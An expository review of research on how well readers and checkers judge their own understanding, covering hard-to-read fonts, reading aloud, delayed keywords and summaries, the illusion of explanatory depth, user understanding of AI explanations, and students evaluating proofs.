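Disfluency might affect how well a person checking a document notices what is wrong with it, even if it doesn't affect memory or problem solving. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) asked students a question with a false premise, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the Ark. Song and Schwarz warned the students that some questions might be ill-formed and told them to answer "can't say" to those. A second experiment asked what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although the right name is Jonah. Both experiments also included a sound question, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

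| Experiment and font | Accepted the false premise | Answered "can't say" | Named Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, easy font | 15 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Moses, hard font | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Joshua, easy font | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Joshua, hard font | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

With the hard font, fewer students accepted the false premise in one question, but fewer also gave the correct answer, Switzerland, to the other. Song and Schwarz conclude that people trust their first answer less when a question is hard to read, which helps only if that answer is wrong and hurts if it is right. The hard font changed which mistakes students made but had little effect on the total number. Across both questions, 47% of answers were correct with either font in the first experiment, and in the second, 43% were correct with the easy font and 45% with the hard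 one.

In the first experiment, four of the 15 students given the hard font named a country other than Switzerland, compared with one of the 17 given the easy font. Doubt might lead someone to write "don't know", but it is less clear why it would lead them to name the wrong country. The groups were small and may simply have differed in what they knew.

Meyer and colleagues put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the easy font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in the hard font, a difference well within chance. But the researchers gave no warning about ill-formed questions. Monteiro's student replication, *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2024), did include the warning, and its result was closer to the original. Of those who knew the story, 23 of 25 answered "two" in the easy font and 18 of 26 in the hard one. Monteiro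 reports this difference as significant (p = .04), although an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about .08. The font made no reliable difference to answers to the Switzerland question.

A hard-to-read font might therefore help only people who are already watching for a trick. None of these experiments varied both the warning and the font, so this is a guess. If it is right, proofreaders should benefit, because they know there are errors to find.

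In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner (2022) tested whether reading aloud or using a hard-to-read font helps people proofread. Nebel (2022) describes their second experiment in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*. People proofread some passages silently, some aloud and some in Sans Forgetica. Each passage had one to five errors of grammar or word choice, of a kind that spelling and grammar checkers tend to miss. People found far more errors when reading aloud than in the other two conditions, and Sans Forgetica was no better than ordinary silent reading.

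People rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally good for proofreading, both before the task and after it, even though they had done much better aloud. Proofreaders also tend to be overconfident. Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2017) found in *Metacognition and proofreading* that proofreaders overestimated the share of errors they would detect.

Roberts and colleagues found that reading aloud improved answers to questions about facts stated in the text in all three experiments that asked them. On questions that required an inference or a sense of the passage as a whole, it helped in only the first of four. The researchers conclude that reading aloud makes the wording of a text stand out in memory, but not its meaning. It should therefore be more useful for catching a missing word or a wrong verb than a false claim or a contradiction between two chapters, though Cushing and Bodner's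 proofreaders were not looking for false claims or contradictions.

Reading aloud is also slower, and people who spend longer on proofreading tend to find more errors. Time alone probably doesn't explain the benefit of reading aloud, because Sans Forgetica should also slow readers down but didn't help them.

### Confidence

Roberts and colleagues also asked people to predict their scores. The average prediction was 64% for passages in an ordinary font and 52% for those in Sans Forgetica, although actual scores were almost the same. The cue account of confidence predicts this effect.

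Other studies have not found this drop in confidence. In experiments by Thompson and colleagues, which Meyer and colleagues review, hard fonts did not reduce people's confidence in their answers to the trick problems. Tietz and colleagues asked readers whether they had understood the article very well. The average rating was 4.3 out of 6 with Arial and 4.0 with the script font. This difference was not reliable, even though readers complained strongly about the script. However, the study had only about 50 readers per font, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop.

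The studies' designs may explain why their results disagree. Roberts's participants read passages in both fonts and could compare them, whereas each of Thompson's and Tietz's participants saw only one. People often ignore a condition that doesn't vary, just as those in Koriat's experiment ignored how long they would have to remember the word pairs. If the effect depends on comparison, printing a whole report in a difficult font would do little to reduce its readers' confidence.

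Even when the font lowers confidence, that helps only overconfident readers. Participants in Roberts's experiment already underestimated their scores by 13 percentage points with the ordinary font, and Sans Forgetica increased the underestimate to 24 points.

For an overconfident reader, the same drop could reduce bias without improving relative accuracy. Suppose a reader predicts 80%, 70% and 60% on three texts and scores 60%, 70% and 50%. The average prediction is 10 points too high. If a hard font lowers each prediction by 12 points, to 68%, 58% and 48%, the average is 2 points too low. But the order of the predictions hasn't changed, so gamma stays at .33 and the reader has no better idea of which text to reread.

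Using a hard font for only some of the texts can make the ranking worse. If only the second text is in the hard font, the predictions become 80%, 58% and 60%. The reader now expects to do worst on the text that went best, and gamma falls to −.33. The font has lowered the reader's confidence in that text for a reason unrelated to how well the reader understood it.

Experiments on belief show a similar failure to discriminate. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow letters on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones true about half the time. The pale print made people less credulous but didn't help them tell which statements to doubt. A difficulty would improve relative accuracy only if it were greater for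 texts the reader has understood badly than for those understood well, and a font is equally hard to read in both.

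## Writing keywords or a summary after a delay

Writing down each text's main ideas from memory might show readers which texts they have understood, because it should be hardest for the ones they have understood badly. A hard font can't show them this, because it makes every text harder to read. Experiments since 2003 have found that writing from memory often improves students' relative accuracy, but only if they write after a delay.

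### The keyword experiment

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) tested whether people learn more when they judge their understanding more accurately. They had 66 students in Chicago read six encyclopedia articles on different subjects, of about 1,100 to 1,600 words each. Straight after reading each article, one group wrote five keywords that captured its essence. A second group read all six articles before writing keywords for each, and a third wrote none. In the instructions, the example keywords for an article on the Titanic were "iceberg", "shipwreck" and "tragedy".

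After reading everything, all the students rated their understanding of each article from 1 to 7. They then answered six multiple-choice questions on each, three about details and three that required inferences. A detail question on Norse settlements asked which of four places the Norse settled first. An inference question asked which modern group most resembles the chieftainships of the Viking period, and the correct answer was urban gangs.

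*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports a gamma of about .70 for students who wrote keywords after the delay and .27 for those who wrote none. A gamma of .70 means that the delayed group ordered about 85% of untied pairs correctly. Students who wrote keywords immediately were also much less accurate than the delayed group. A later meta-analysis gives .58 and .28 for the same experiment, probably because it counted only the inference questions. With 22 students per group, the true benefit is uncertain and could be as small as about .1.

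### Choosing what to reread

After the test, students learned their total score but not their score on each article. They could then reread as many articles as they liked before taking a second test, in which half of the questions were new. The first column below shows the correlation between students' ratings and their choices of what to reread. A strongly negative figure means students chose the articles they had rated lowest.

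| Keywords | Ratings and choices | First test, chosen articles | First test, skipped articles | Second test, chosen articles | Second test, skipped articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | −.79 | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| At once | −.35 | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| None | −.36 | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

All three groups reread between two and three articles on average, but the delayed group was much better at picking the ones it had understood badly. On the second test, that group answered 69% of the repeated questions and 66% of the new ones correctly, while the other groups scored between 51% and 56% on both kinds.

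The three groups had done about equally well on the first test, so writing keywords had not in itself taught the students more. Thiede and colleagues concluded that more accurate judgments had helped students choose better which articles to reread, and that this had raised their scores. But better choices probably don't explain the whole improvement. Every group reread its chosen articles once, but the delayed group went from the lowest score on those articles to the highest. Trying to recall the articles may also have helped these students work out what to look for when they reread them.

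The other groups' poor choices are surprising because these students had just answered questions on every article. People are usually fairly good at judging answers they have already given, so the students could have picked the articles whose questions they had found hard.

### Summaries

Summaries gave similar results. In Thiede and Anderson's *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (2003), college students summarized each text immediately, summarized it after reading the remaining texts, or wrote nothing. Gamma was .60 with delayed summaries and .28 with none in the first experiment, and .55 and .23 in the second. Engelen and colleagues report that students whose summaries included more of a text's ideas tended to score higher on the test, so the content of a summary was also useful evidence of comprehension.

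### Why the delay should matter

According to the usual explanation, a reader who has just finished a text still remembers many of its words and details, whether or not they have worked out how these fit together. They can think of five plausible keywords even for a text they barely understood. Writing keywords right away feels about equally easy for every text, so it gives the reader little reason to rate their understanding of one lower than another.

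Memory for a text's wording and separate statements fades while the person reads other texts, but the situation model lasts longer. After the delay, the reader has to rely on the situation model to write keywords. Few words will come to mind if that model is poor, so the task becomes easy for some texts and hard for others.

The test also comes after a delay, and its inference questions require the same situation model. Readers are therefore likely to score well on a text whose keywords came easily. In terms of the cue account, the delay makes ease of writing more diagnostic. This explanation is less convincing for the detail questions, which made up half of the 2003 test, although readers also had to remember those details after a delay.

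Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, tested this explanation by looking at what students' judgments were related to. Students who wrote summaries after a delay based their judgments more on the gist of a text, while those who wrote immediately relied more on details. In a 2010 experiment by Thiede and others, most students said they had judged their comprehension by how much of the text they could recall, whether they had written a summary immediately, later or not at all. But the amount they could recall was a good guide only for those who had written after a delay. The two findings are compatible if readers always go by how much they can recall, and the delay changes what they can recall.

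### Which delay matters

The keyword experiment left other explanations open. Students who wrote keywords immediately then read the remaining articles before rating their understanding, so they waited longer than the delayed group and might have forgotten which keywords had come easily. The delayed group also wrote all its keywords in one sitting, which may have made the articles easier to compare.

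Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, varied these intervals separately in two experiments and found that only the delay between reading and writing mattered. In two further experiments, accuracy did not improve when readers waited and then thought about a text, or read keywords instead of producing them. Postponing the judgment did not help either. The 2003 experiment had already suggested this, because the students who wrote no keywords also rated their understanding only after reading all six articles.

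A recent experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests that waiting alone does not make judgments more accurate. They had 59 Chinese students read texts in Chinese and English. Gamma averaged .64 in a session where students judged each text and took its test right after reading it, but only .05 in a later session designed to put a delay between reading and judging. Nobody wrote keywords or summaries, so this doesn't contradict the keyword effect.

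The size of the drop is doubtful, however. The session with the interval always came a week after the other, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed. Individual gammas in that session had a standard deviation of .92, so most must have been close to −1 or 1, probably because each person had very few untied pairs.

### Readers who judge without trying to recall

Ariel and colleagues found that when people are asked "How well did you understand this?", they generally don't try to recall the text. Postponing the judgment would help if they did. In five online experiments with 703 people, most participants read a short text about minerals. Some then rated, for instance, how confident they were that they understood how minerals are made, and later answered that question on a test.

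In one experiment, the researchers showed some participants the answer by asking how confident they were that they understood that minerals are made by geological processes. With word pairs, people usually judge better when they can't see the answer, because they try to recall it and notice whether they succeed. Here, participants who saw the answer judged better (gamma = .17) than those who did not (gamma = −.06), which suggests that the second group had not tried to recall it.

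In the last experiment, some of the 260 participants had to write an answer to each question and then saw the correct answer before rating their understanding.

| After reading each section | Final test score | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41% | – |
| Rated their understanding | 47% | .01 |
| Answered questions and saw the answers | 58% | – |
| Answered, saw the answers and rated their understanding | 67% | .25 |

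Recall improved learning and relative accuracy. Average confidence was about the same with recall (77 out of 100) as without it (72), but scores were higher with recall, so the gap between confidence and performance shrank from about 25 points to 10. Readers rated their understanding rather than predicting their scores, so these gaps are only a rough measure of overconfidence.

A gamma of .25 is still low, given that the final test repeated questions people had already answered. One likely reason is that they learned from the corrections. Someone who got a question wrong but remembered the correction would later answer correctly, so failing at first no longer predicted failing later. These participants also answered immediately after reading each section, when recall should be a poorer guide to later performance.

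### How well the benefit holds up

A 2020 meta-analysis covered exercises meant to make readers judge their situation model. In an earlier meta-analysis, the same researchers had found an average correlation of .24 for readers without special instructions. The 2020 analysis pooled 28 effect sizes from experiments with 2,236 school and university students, who read explanatory texts and answered questions that required them to infer or apply something. The average correlation between judgments and scores was .14 without an exercise and .41 with one. If these figures are read as gammas, the exercises raised the share of pairs in the right order from 57% to about 70%.

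The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.60. The table gives the benefit of each exercise in the same units.

| Exercise | Effect sizes | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling readers to expect inference questions | 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 |
| Writing a summary after a delay | 6 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
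| Drawing a map of the text's ideas while reading | 2 | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Writing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
| Explaining the text to oneself | 2 | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 |
| Rereading | 6 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

None of the differences between exercises was reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The high figure for diagrams comes from only two experiments, and their texts described chains of causes and effects. Diagrams suit such texts well, but many texts aren't structured that way.

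Writing keywords or summaries had no reliable effect on comprehension itself. It can help readers learn more only if they use their more accurate judgments of what they understood to decide what to study.

The meta-analysis found some sign of publication bias, since small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. Adding four hypothetical studies to replace them lowered the average benefit only slightly, to 0.41. The researchers also calculated that it would take 843 unpublished results averaging zero to make the overall effect nonsignificant. Fewer would be needed if the unpublished results were negative on average.

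A more serious concern is that most of the evidence comes from papers written or co-written by Keith Thiede, who proposed the keyword effect. All five positive results for summaries came from those papers, and the only other summary result was slightly negative. Of the seven results for keywords, only two came from papers without him, one positive and one slightly negative.

The positive one is *The keyword effect* (Waldeyer and Roelle, 2020), a conceptual replication, which tested the same idea without copying the original experiment exactly. Gamma was .43 for the 34 learners who wrote delayed keywords and .11 for the 31 who did not. This is good independent support for the effect, although both groups were less accurate than those in 2003.

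### Schoolchildren and their teachers

De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues (2011), in *Generating keywords improves metacomprehension and self-regulation*, found that delayed keywords helped sixth and seventh graders but not fourth graders. Among the sixth graders, gamma was .42 with keywords and .00 without. Younger children may find it too hard to pick out a text's central ideas, or to write keywords and judge their understanding at the same time.

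Engelen and colleagues then tried the exercise with 255 Dutch sixth graders and found no benefit. Gamma was .09 with keywords, .05 with summaries and .17 with neither. The texts averaged only 306 words, and most questions paraphrased facts stated in them, so a situation model may not have helped much. But De Bruin and colleagues had found a benefit with the same texts and questions. Their groups of sixth graders were about half as large, so chance may have exaggerated it.

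Engelen and colleagues also asked teachers to judge which texts each pupil had understood. Seeing a pupil's keywords or summaries didn't help the teachers, whose gamma averaged −.02. In a second experiment, the teachers didn't know whose work they were reading, and gamma was .23 for keywords and −.10 for summaries. The most useful cue may be how easily the words came to the writer, which no one else can see. If so, a reviewer who summarizes a chapter for an editor may learn more about their own understanding by writing the summary than the editor does by reading it.

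Pao (2014), in *Effects of Keyword Generation and Peer Collaboration on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, compared writing keywords with rereading among seventh graders. This is a stricter test than comparing keywords with no exercise, because both groups spend extra time on the text. The 2020 meta-analysis lists the study among those that found no benefit for relative accuracy. Students who wrote keywords were less overconfident when looking back on the test than when predicting their scores, but they didn't score any higher.

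In Pao's second experiment, all students answered practice questions, some alone and some with a partner. Those who worked with a partner were more overconfident, but only if they had reread the texts instead of writing keywords. Discussing a text with someone may make readers feel they understand it better than they do.

### Comparing one's recall with the right answer

Waiting doesn't help people who confidently recall something wrong, like the optometry students Noushad and colleagues studied. Those students would have needed to compare their diagrams with a correct one.

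John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko found that people judge their learning of a text's key ideas more accurately if they try to recall each idea and then explicitly compare their answer with the correct one. They recommend this comparison in a review described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Back to School*.

In Waldeyer and Roelle's study, learners who compared their keywords with an expert's had better relative accuracy than those who only wrote their own, but the comparison also made them underconfident. Perhaps they took every difference from the expert's list as a mistake, although two people can understand a text equally well and choose different words. Writing delayed keywords without the comparison didn't reduce bias.

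These results make the exercise more useful for deciding what to reread than for deciding when to stop. Comparing an answer with a standard also requires someone to have the right answer. A student who checks a summary against the textbook learns only whether the summary matches the book.

### Long documents and errors

The experiments used separate texts, mostly a few hundred to 1,600 words long, and asked readers to compare how well they understood them. A long report is different because its sections share a subject and build on one another. Writing a delayed summary may not help readers judge how well they understood different parts of the same text. It made no difference in one experiment that measured accuracy within each of two obscure texts. If the benefit extends to long reports, readers could finish several chapters, write a few lines on each from memory, and reread the chapters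 they could write least about.

Writing keywords or a summary after a delay would help the reader understand the report, but these experiments don't show whether it would help them find errors, because none asked anyone to look for mistakes. Someone who has understood a false argument can summarize it accurately, and the ease of doing so would make them more confident.

Waiting could make it harder to check details. The exercise is supposed to work because wording and small facts fade, leaving the reader with the gist. Many errors in a report are in those details, such as a wrong figure, a misquoted source or a missing "not". Keywords written from memory are more likely to help the reader find a conflict between the main claims of two chapters, because they put both claims side by side. The reader still has to remember each claim correctly and notice that they can't both be true.

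## Explaining a text or a device to oneself

Writing a summary shows readers how much of a text they can recall. Explaining the text also requires them to say how one thing leads to another, which people often find harder than they expected. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named this the illusion of explanatory depth, after asking people about ordinary things, such as zippers and can openers, that most people use easily and believe they understand.

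*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. They then had to write step-by-step explanations of four of these, linking the steps in a causal chain. Next, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. People gave lower ratings after writing their explanations than before.

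The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*. But *The illusion of understanding*, a Skeptophilia blog post that quotes the original paper, reports that the result also held for younger and less educated people, and that ratings still fell, though by less, when the researchers warned people about the coming test.

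Rozenblit and Keil also asked about other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, ratings did not fall for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and fell much less for facts and stories than for devices. If people lowered their ratings only because they were asked twice, their ratings for capital cities and movie plots should have fallen as much as their ratings for devices.

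### Seeing the parts and knowing how they work

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people look at the visible parts of a device and forget about the hidden ones. People looking at a zipper can see the teeth and the slider, and may mistake this for knowing how the slider joins the teeth. They would notice that the information is in the object and not in their heads only if they had to explain the zipper without looking at it.

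People may also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. Someone rating their understanding of a speaker might likewise rate how well they know how to use it, and by that standard a high rating would be correct.

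People are less likely to make either mistake about facts. A person who can't name a country's capital notices as soon as they try, but an explanation has no obvious end, and a vague one can feel complete.

People may also count what they could easily look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this idea to search engines and AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. It could also grow if people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

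### Explaining a zipper and doubting a helicopter

The fall in ratings is usually explained by saying that explaining a device reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of that device. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking people to explain one item and then rate all six again, including the five they had not explained. The items in the first two experiments were all mechanical devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

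In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the average drop on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Second (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

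Explaining how a zipper works made people less sure that they understood helicopters and even snow. In all three experiments, ratings fell at least as much for the unexplained items as for the explained one. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining a different item lowers ratings more, because the pattern varied from item to item. In an unpublished 2015 study, Roeder and Nelson had also found that explaining one policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding of another, but the study had no comparison group.

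Some of the drop has nothing to do with explaining, because in the second experiment ratings fell about half as far after copying as after explaining. People may reconsider when they see a question again, and they tend to give higher ratings the first time they use a subjective scale. For the explained item, there is only weak evidence that ratings fell further than after copying. The extra drop was barely significant in the second experiment (p = .046), and only on a one-sided test. In the third, the difference from copying was just 0.06 points. Each person explained only one item, so these averages are less certain than those for the other items.

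Part of the apparent illusion may also be uncertainty about what the question means. The first and second experiments used the same six devices. In the first, people received no guidance on what "understand" meant, and their initial ratings averaged 4.0. In the second, people were told to consider whether they could state precisely how each step causes the next, and their initial ratings averaged about 3.5. The participants were different people, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It is also larger than the effect of explaining itself, which lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more than copying did.

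### Explaining a text while reading it

Metacomprehension researchers ask readers to explain each text as they read it, to help them notice which texts they have understood better than others. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede introduced this exercise, called self-explanation, to the field in 2008. They told readers to ask themselves what new information each paragraph added, how it related to earlier paragraphs and whether it raised new questions. Readers had to explain to themselves what each paragraph meant before going on to the next.

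The exercise should work because it makes readers build a situation model, and they can feel how well this is going. A reader who can't say how falling sea temperatures connect with the previous paragraph about ice sheets has found a gap in their understanding of that text, but may have no such trouble with the next. Readers can rank the two texts more accurately by this difference than by how familiar the subjects are. In the 2008 experiments, both self-explanation and rereading improved relative accuracy. The results also suggested that readers with a limited working memory judge less accurately because they can't follow the text and also monitor how well they are building the model.

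Griffin and colleagues used the same instructions in 2019 with 160 undergraduates, who read six texts and predicted their scores on five questions about each. A quarter of the students explained the texts to themselves, a quarter learned that the test would require them to connect different parts of a text, a quarter did both, and a quarter did neither. The figures below, estimated from the published test statistics, show how much higher the average correlation between predictions and inference scores was in each of the first three groups than in the group that did neither.

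| Instructions | Increase in correlation |
|---|---|
| Explain the text to yourself | .27 |
| Expect questions that connect ideas | .28 |
| Both | .41 |

Self-explanation alone thus raised the correlation by about as much as the usual average correlation for readers who do no exercise. The 2020 meta-analysis of such exercises found a smaller and less certain benefit for self-explanation, but from only two results. In this experiment, self-explanation had no reliable effect on how well students could predict their memory scores, which fits the idea that readers learn about their situation model from explaining, and not about their memory for details.

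Explaining may help even more when someone makes sure readers do it. In a separate study that Griffin and colleagues describe, students worked individually and received prompts to explain as they read. Their inference scores improved substantially, while their memory scores did not. In the 2019 experiment, where students had only the initial instructions and an example, explaining did not reliably improve either score.

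### Expecting to explain and expecting a test

People who know they will have to explain something may read it differently, so an experiment on explaining has to separate the effect of explaining from the effect of expecting to explain. Fukaya did this in 2013 and found that producing an explanation improved relative accuracy but expecting to produce one did not. An editor who wants a reviewer to better judge their own understanding of a chapter would therefore have to ask for an explanation, because telling the reviewer to be ready to give one may not help.

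This finding seems to conflict with the benefit of expecting a particular kind of test, since in both cases readers only know what is coming. The difference may be that readers who expect to explain a text can still assume that explaining means repeating it, which is how many students seem to think of comprehension anyway. If they know that questions will require connecting different parts of the text, they have a standard for judging their understanding. No one seems to have compared the two warnings directly, so this is only a possible explanation.

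Telling students what kind of test to expect helps even if they have already read the text, so it must affect how they judge their understanding. Griffin and colleagues think it also directs their attention while they read, because the effect was smaller when students were told after reading (0.57 standard deviations) than before (0.69). With only 24 and 40 students in these groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

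If the two instructions worked in separate ways, their benefits should add up to about .55, but the table shows that students who received both gained only .41. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the two make separate contributions, since each improved accuracy even when students already had the other. That is correct, but the experiment was too small to rule out some overlap. The shortfall of .14 could have arisen by chance, and so could one twice as large.

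Griffin and colleagues see a practical advantage in test expectancy. They argue that a student who knows that understanding means connecting ideas can apply this anywhere, while one who writes keywords because an experimenter requires it may learn nothing to use on the next book. In support, they cite a finding that the minority of college readers who said they judged their comprehension by how well they could link a text's ideas had better relative accuracy than others. So did seventh and eighth graders whose early schooling had emphasized deep understanding and inference, and these pupils also made better choices about what to study again. Both findings are correlational. In the 2019 experiments, students made their judgments soon after receiving the instruction, so the results don't show whether anyone still used it a month later.

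The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an undergraduate course in research methods. In *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues (2016) told some students what kind of test to expect and asked them to explain texts from the assigned readings to themselves. These students had better relative accuracy than a comparison group, studied more effectively when they could return to the readings, and scored higher on quizzes. Since they received both instructions, it is unclear which one helped. Their absolute accuracy improved too, though this may partly reflect their higher scores.

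### Explanations of AI systems

In the experiments above, people produced the explanations themselves, but users of AI systems usually receive explanations someone else has designed, often for a single decision. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's short employment history as the main reason. A user can understand this explanation completely and still not know how the system would treat someone with a longer history and larger debts.

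In 2021, Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who had been given explanations of an AI system's decisions. People rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it, much as they do with zippers. But this only compares one opinion with another. Asking people to predict the system's decision in a new case is a stricter test, because the prediction is either right or wrong. It also shows whether they have learned how the system behaves or only why it made one decision.

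*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a similar problem with a system that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers in ordinary language. The researchers altered the system's input and examined whether the explanations helped people work out what it could and couldn't do. Participants had difficulty using the explanations to judge the system's abilities accurately, even though the researchers had kept the case simple.

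Every explanation leaves something out, which is part of the difficulty. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which users took an explanation of one decision as a general rule, or read more into a highlighted image than it supported. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people are especially likely to misread an explanation if they struggle to identify what it doesn't specify. The zipper poses a similar problem, because its visible parts distract people from the hidden ones.

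One of these two papers proposes giving users several explanations that complement each other, and the other proposes guiding them through an explanation in conversation. The 2025 paper questions whether letting users explore a system interactively is enough, because they may have more information and still not understand the system. More information also helps only users who want it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that explanations increase the feeling of understanding, and that someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may skip them because they believe they already know how it "thinks". This argument is based on psychology, not on a measurement of how often users skip explanations, but it fits the pattern of students who stop studying a chapter because it feels learned.

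Explanations might be more useful if the user had to do some of the explaining. Before accepting a system's explanation of one loan decision, a user could predict its decision on a second application, say why, and then check the prediction against what the system decides.

### Lower ratings and better rankings

Explaining how a device works lowers people's inflated ratings of how well they understand it. Explaining texts while reading helps people tell which ones they understood well and which they understood badly. Neither result implies the other, though the two can look like a single effect in which explaining gives people an accurate view of their own knowledge.

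If a person tries to explain a zipper and then lowers all their ratings by half a point, the ranking of those ratings stays the same, and so does gamma. The same is true when a hard-to-read font lowers every prediction equally. Something close to this happened in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, where people lowered their ratings of things they had not explained and had learned nothing new about. They seem to have drawn a general conclusion about how much they know. That conclusion may well have been correct, but they could not use it to judge whether they understood helicopters better than sewing machines.

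The 2019 experiment is the opposite case. Self-explanation clearly improved students' ranking of the texts but did not noticeably change their overall confidence. Their average predictions differed from those of other students by only about 0.14 of a question out of five, which was well within chance.

The two effects can also occur together. In another of the 2019 experiments, students who learned that the test would require them to connect ideas predicted scores 0.85 standard deviations lower than students who expected questions about details. Their predictions also fit their inference scores better than their memory scores. But they may have lowered their predictions simply because the test sounded harder, which would not have helped them rank the texts.

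Much of the difference probably comes from how many of the items people explain. Readers who explain every text succeed or fail at each one separately, while someone who explains one device out of six has evidence about that device alone. People who explained all six might rank their understanding of them more accurately afterwards. Testing this would require a score for every device, two sets of ratings, and more than the four explanations that each participant wrote in 2002, since four items give only six pairs to compare.

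Trying to explain one difficult argument in a long document may be enough to make a reviewer more cautious about approving the whole. To decide which chapters to reread, the reviewer would have to explain each one and notice where they got stuck. Even then, a wrong explanation can be as easy to produce as a right one, so there is good reason to give people an expert's explanation to compare with their own, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

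## Proofs, spreadsheets and software: do checkers know what they have missed?

Someone who tries to explain a chapter may find out where their understanding stops. Checking the chapter for errors is less revealing, because an error the checker has missed looks to them like any sound sentence. A checker who approves a document is claiming that it has no errors beyond those already marked. A student who predicts three right answers out of five can soon compare that prediction with a score, but checkers rarely get a score because nobody has a complete list of the errors.

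The detection rate is the share of errors that a checker finds. Checkers know how many errors they found but not how many there were, so someone who finds six may have found all of them or six out of 20. To measure detection, researchers need texts whose errors they already know, as in the 1982 search for contradictions. Some researchers also asked checkers how much they thought they had found. When researchers did not ask, their results show how much people missed but not whether they realized it.

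### Students judging proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Half were training to teach mathematics. The students first tried to prove that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, and two succeeded. All eight then judged four short arguments that earlier students had submitted as proofs of this theorem.

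One argument is valid. A number that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and squaring these gives

(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Either way, the square is one more than a multiple of 3, so it can't be a multiple of 3 itself. The table describes all four arguments and shows how many of the eight students judged each one correctly.

| Argument | First judgment | Final judgment |
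|---|---|---|
| The valid proof | 5 | 8 |
| Goes from n² = 3x straight to "3 divides n", without a reason | 4 | 6 |
| Assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is, which is the converse | 2 | 7 |
| Splits into odd and even cases and uses n for two different numbers | 4 | 5 |

Only 15 of the 32 first judgments were right, and Selden and Selden remark that the students would have done about as well by chance. That is a little harsh, because it counts nine answers of "unsure" as wrong. Of the 23 definite judgments, 15 (65%) were right. In every definite judgment that was wrong, first or final, a student had judged a faulty argument to be correct.

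By the end of the interviews, 26 of the students' 32 judgments were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, had asked the students questions, answered some of theirs, encouraged them to keep thinking and stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. Someone checking a proof alone gets none of this help, so their accuracy may be closer to what the students first achieved.

Students mostly noticed local problems, such as a wrong symbol or an algebra slip. They spent much of their time on a passage in the argument with odd and even cases that contained four slips but did not affect whether the argument was a proof. Few asked whether an argument proved the right theorem. Only two students correctly said that one argument proved the converse, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves. Attempting the work before checking someone else's may therefore help, although one of these two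 misread another argument because it resembled her own false start.

When Selden and Selden asked students how they read proofs, the students said they went step by step, made sure everything had support and read more than once. These descriptions sounded competent but were a poor guide to how well the students judged the arguments. One student spent 15 minutes on the argument with odd and even cases and then approved it, objecting only to a point of notation. Another called the argument for the converse the easiest to understand and accepted it as a proof.

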